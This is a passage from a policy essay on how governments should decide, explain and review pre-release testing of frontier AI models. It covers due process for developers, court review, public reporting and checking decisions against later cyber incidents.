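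The Force could recommend published pass criteria, but its early work has focused on other things. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton and Cairncross are to lead a working group on the September accord, and Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The Force also commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", but this seems to refer to models and developers, not officials.

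Some of the people involved already have a strong interest in the answer. David Sacks, who sits on the advisory council and is an outside participant in the Force, had warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. Michael's department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. The conflict-of-interest rule that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for reviewers would also make sense for anyone who hears appeals.

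Representative Lori Trahan objected that Congress has not authorised the Force. The Force can advise the president without that authorisation, but only Congress could create a licensing scheme or a new right of appeal.

### Testing before UK AISI

The Trump administration has reportedly asked developers to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI does. American officials may reasonably want to know about a dangerous capability before a foreign government does, even a friendly one. The executive order might already give US agencies this priority, because the government's 30 days of access come before release to "other trusted partners". If UK AISI counts as a partner, it could wait a month for a model that American testers already have.

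Testing second would matter less for UK AISI if developers delayed their launches to give both institutes enough time, but they have commercial reasons not to. UK AISI might then get a week with a model, and if it found no problems, it could fairly report only that it had found none in that time. The public would also lose its best check on an American decision, because UK AISI is the large government tester that still publishes and doesn't answer to the White House. If both institutes started on the same day, each could work without knowing the other's results, and a disagreement between them would be informative.

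### What a reasoned decision contains

If a reviewer has to write down its reasons, others can check them. The second column of the table shows what an unfavourable decision might contain under the invented rule with the 10% limit. The other columns describe two real publications, UK AISI's December 2026 report on the Zero Energy cyber range and CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

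| Element | Invented decision | UK AISI on Zero Energy | CAISI on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The March 1 version | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 |
| Access given | Safeguards off, with the right to train the model | Safeguards disabled | Downloaded models, run on CAISI's own servers |
| Tests and conditions | 20 networks, ten attempts on each, 50 million tokens per attempt | One range, no internet access, no defenders | 19 benchmarks |
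| Results | 14 takeovers in 200 attempts; the true rate could be almost 11% | Success in all 11 finished runs, and in all 12 | Scores alongside those of American models |
| Threshold applied | Below 10%, with 95% confidence | None | None |
| Dissent | One tester would have passed the model | None | None |
| Limits | No defenders, and no test of help to human attackers | A misconfigured router, and no test of help to human attackers | Doesn't cover DeepSeek's own online service |
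| Conditions and expiry | Vetted organisations only; second review within six months | None | None |

The dissent is the least familiar entry. Suppose nine of the 14 takeovers happened on two networks with the same weakness. One tester thinks this counts a single lucky trick nine times. Her colleagues reply that real companies share weaknesses too, so an attacker with that trick would get into many of them. Both positions are sensible, and someone hearing an appeal would want to know that the decision depended on this question, which the number of takeovers alone would not show.

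The two published reports cover the first four rows well. A reader can work out some of the uncertainty in UK AISI's result, since 12 successes in 12 independent runs show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is above about 78%. The last rows are empty because neither body was making a decision. A government that wanted a reasoned decision could start with a report like these and add the threshold, the disagreement and the consequence.

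Neither body claims to certify that models are safe. When the British government set up the institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator and its evaluations were not meant to designate any system as "safe". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the tasks the Commerce Department gave CAISI in 2025, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations but not certification. When a developer advertises government testing, customers might therefore wrongly assume that the government has certified the model as safe.

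Officials can add a verdict to even a careful technical report when they announce it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as evidence that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The test results may support the first claim, but the second is a policy judgement, and a reasoned decision would keep it separate from the findings.

### What the developer is owed

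A developer needs to know that its model is about to fail review before the decision is final, while it can still point out a mistake. At a minimum, it should get notice of the proposed decision, the evidence behind it, time to respond, and an appeal to someone who didn't make the decision.

An American court has already required much of this in a national security case. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the government had to tell the company about the action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court didn't require officials to reveal classified information, and it didn't decide whether the projects were dangerous.

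A developer could use *Ralls* to argue that the Constitution entitles it to an explanation, even if an executive order doesn't. Its case would be easier to make if officials had taken an existing product offline than if they had delayed a new one, because Ralls already owned its projects when Obama acted. A developer also owns its unreleased model, but it is less clear that the developer has a protected right to release it.

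These steps could fit into 30 days if the testers worked quickly. They could finish by day 16 and send provisional findings on day 18. The developer could then have a week to reply, which would leave the reviewer five days to read the reply and rerun any tests in doubt. If a model already in use posed an immediate danger, officials could act first and hold the hearing within days, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

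The appeal should probably be narrower than the review. A developer might show that the testers used the wrong version of the model, departed from the agreed conditions, miscounted the successes or applied a different threshold to a competitor. An appeal panel could settle these points by reading the logs. Whoever sets the standard should decide whether 10% is a sensible limit, because the limit would rarely be final if every developer could reopen it on appeal. If the evidence is too secret for the developer to see, a lawyer with a security clearance could examine it and represent the developer.

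### What a court could review

Federal courts normally review agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside those that are arbitrary or unlawful. Neither of the main federal routes for dealing with a frontier model fits this kind of review well.

The executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The Administrative Procedure Act still applies, but it generally allows courts to review only final agency actions, which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. The "covered frontier model" label imposes no duty, so a judge would probably dismiss a challenge to it, even if customers and officials treated it as very important.

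If the president made the decision himself, the Act wouldn't apply, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that he is not an agency. Moving decisions about models from the Commerce Department to the White House would therefore make them harder to challenge as well as more political.

The other route is export control, which the Commerce Department used against Fable 5. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts functions under the main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts on public comment, formal hearings and judicial review. An exception is civil penalties, which the department may impose only after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. A developer that thinks a restriction is mistaken therefore has a right to a hearing only if it disobeys and faces a fine, and that hearing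 is about the fine.

The department's regulations allow some internal appeals, which go to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. Jeffrey Kessler held that post in June, and his boss sent the letter to Anthropic.

Courts can still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers under the statute. The second claim is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Commerce Department couldn't restrict its access to American exports over human rights abuses. The appeals court noted that ordinary review was unavailable and found that the company was unlikely to show an error extreme enough for the court to intervene. A developer would have no chance on that ground if its only complaint were that the testers had miscounted.

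Congress could close these gaps without making everything public. It could let courts review any decision that delays or restricts a model, limit that review to whether officials followed their own criteria, and let judges read secret evidence in private. This would work only if officials had already written their criteria.

### What the public is owed

The public could get a short summary of each decision, with the reasons and whatever evidence is safe to publish. It doesn't need the developer's full file. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these decisions are of "immense public consequence" and that officials should explain them publicly, according to the version of the AP story in the Argentine newspaper La Nación.

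A yearly record of all decisions would also help, because each explanation can sound reasonable even when the overall pattern is unfair. It could give the number of models reviewed, how many crossed the threshold, how long reviews took, and how many decisions officials changed after an appeal. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the body involved in the Ralls case, works largely in secret but publishes similar figures. For 2023, it reported 233 full transaction notices and 128 investigations.

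Published totals reveal more about each company when there are few of them. If only five developers took part and the record showed that one model had failed, reporters would soon work out which one. Officials could delay the figures by a year, by which time most frontier models are out of date. Congressional committees could see the names, the reasons and the threshold earlier, and ask why two similar models were treated differently.

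### Checking decisions against later incidents

A reviewer that passes a model is predicting that it won't cause unacceptable harm. An outside body could later compare such predictions with what happened, but only if they were specific enough to check. Lutnick used the phrase "appropriate safeguards" when he partly restored Mythos 5, which is compatible with almost any later event. A reviewer could instead record a 2% chance that the model will contribute to a $1 billion cyberattack within a year.

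Serious attacks are rare, so the comparison would take a long time to become informative. Suppose the reviewer passes 20 models and gives each a 2% chance of such an attack. If it is right, and the models' risks are independent, the chance of no attack at all is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

If the true risk is five times higher, at 10% per model, the chance is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

so a clean year would be mildly reassuring, but it could easily happen under a reviewer that had badly underestimated the risk.

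A reviewer could get evidence sooner by also predicting smaller events, such as how many serious jailbreaks testers will find in six months, or whether the model's score will double once someone builds better tools for it. Some of the data could come from the reporting system that Michael is designing and the incident reports that California already collects. An outside team could also retest a few old models each year. If a model that passed after compromising 4% of the test networks can now compromise 30% of them, the reviewer's safety margin was too small, even if no criminal has yet used the model this way.

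Connecting an attack to a model is often difficult. The developer's logs may show a criminal's use of a model on its servers, but there may be no record if he downloaded the model. A model's involvement also doesn't prove that the reviewer was wrong, because the criminal might have succeeded with an older model.

False fails are even harder to find, because no one can observe whether a model kept from the public would have been harmless if released. The best evidence may come from competitors. If a rival releases a model with similar scores and safeguards, and a year passes without serious misuse, officials should ask whether they were too strict with the model they failed. They could also look at what happened when vetted customers used the failed model, though these customers are less likely to misuse it than the public.

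The agency that reviews AI models shouldn't also be the one that investigates whether its decisions were sound. In American aviation, the FAA certifies aircraft, but a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. The board can't ground an aircraft or change a rule, but it publishes its findings, and the department has to answer its safety recommendations within 90 days. An equivalent for AI would need access to the reviewer's original decision, the pass threshold and the test logs, including those for models that officials later decided should not have been released.
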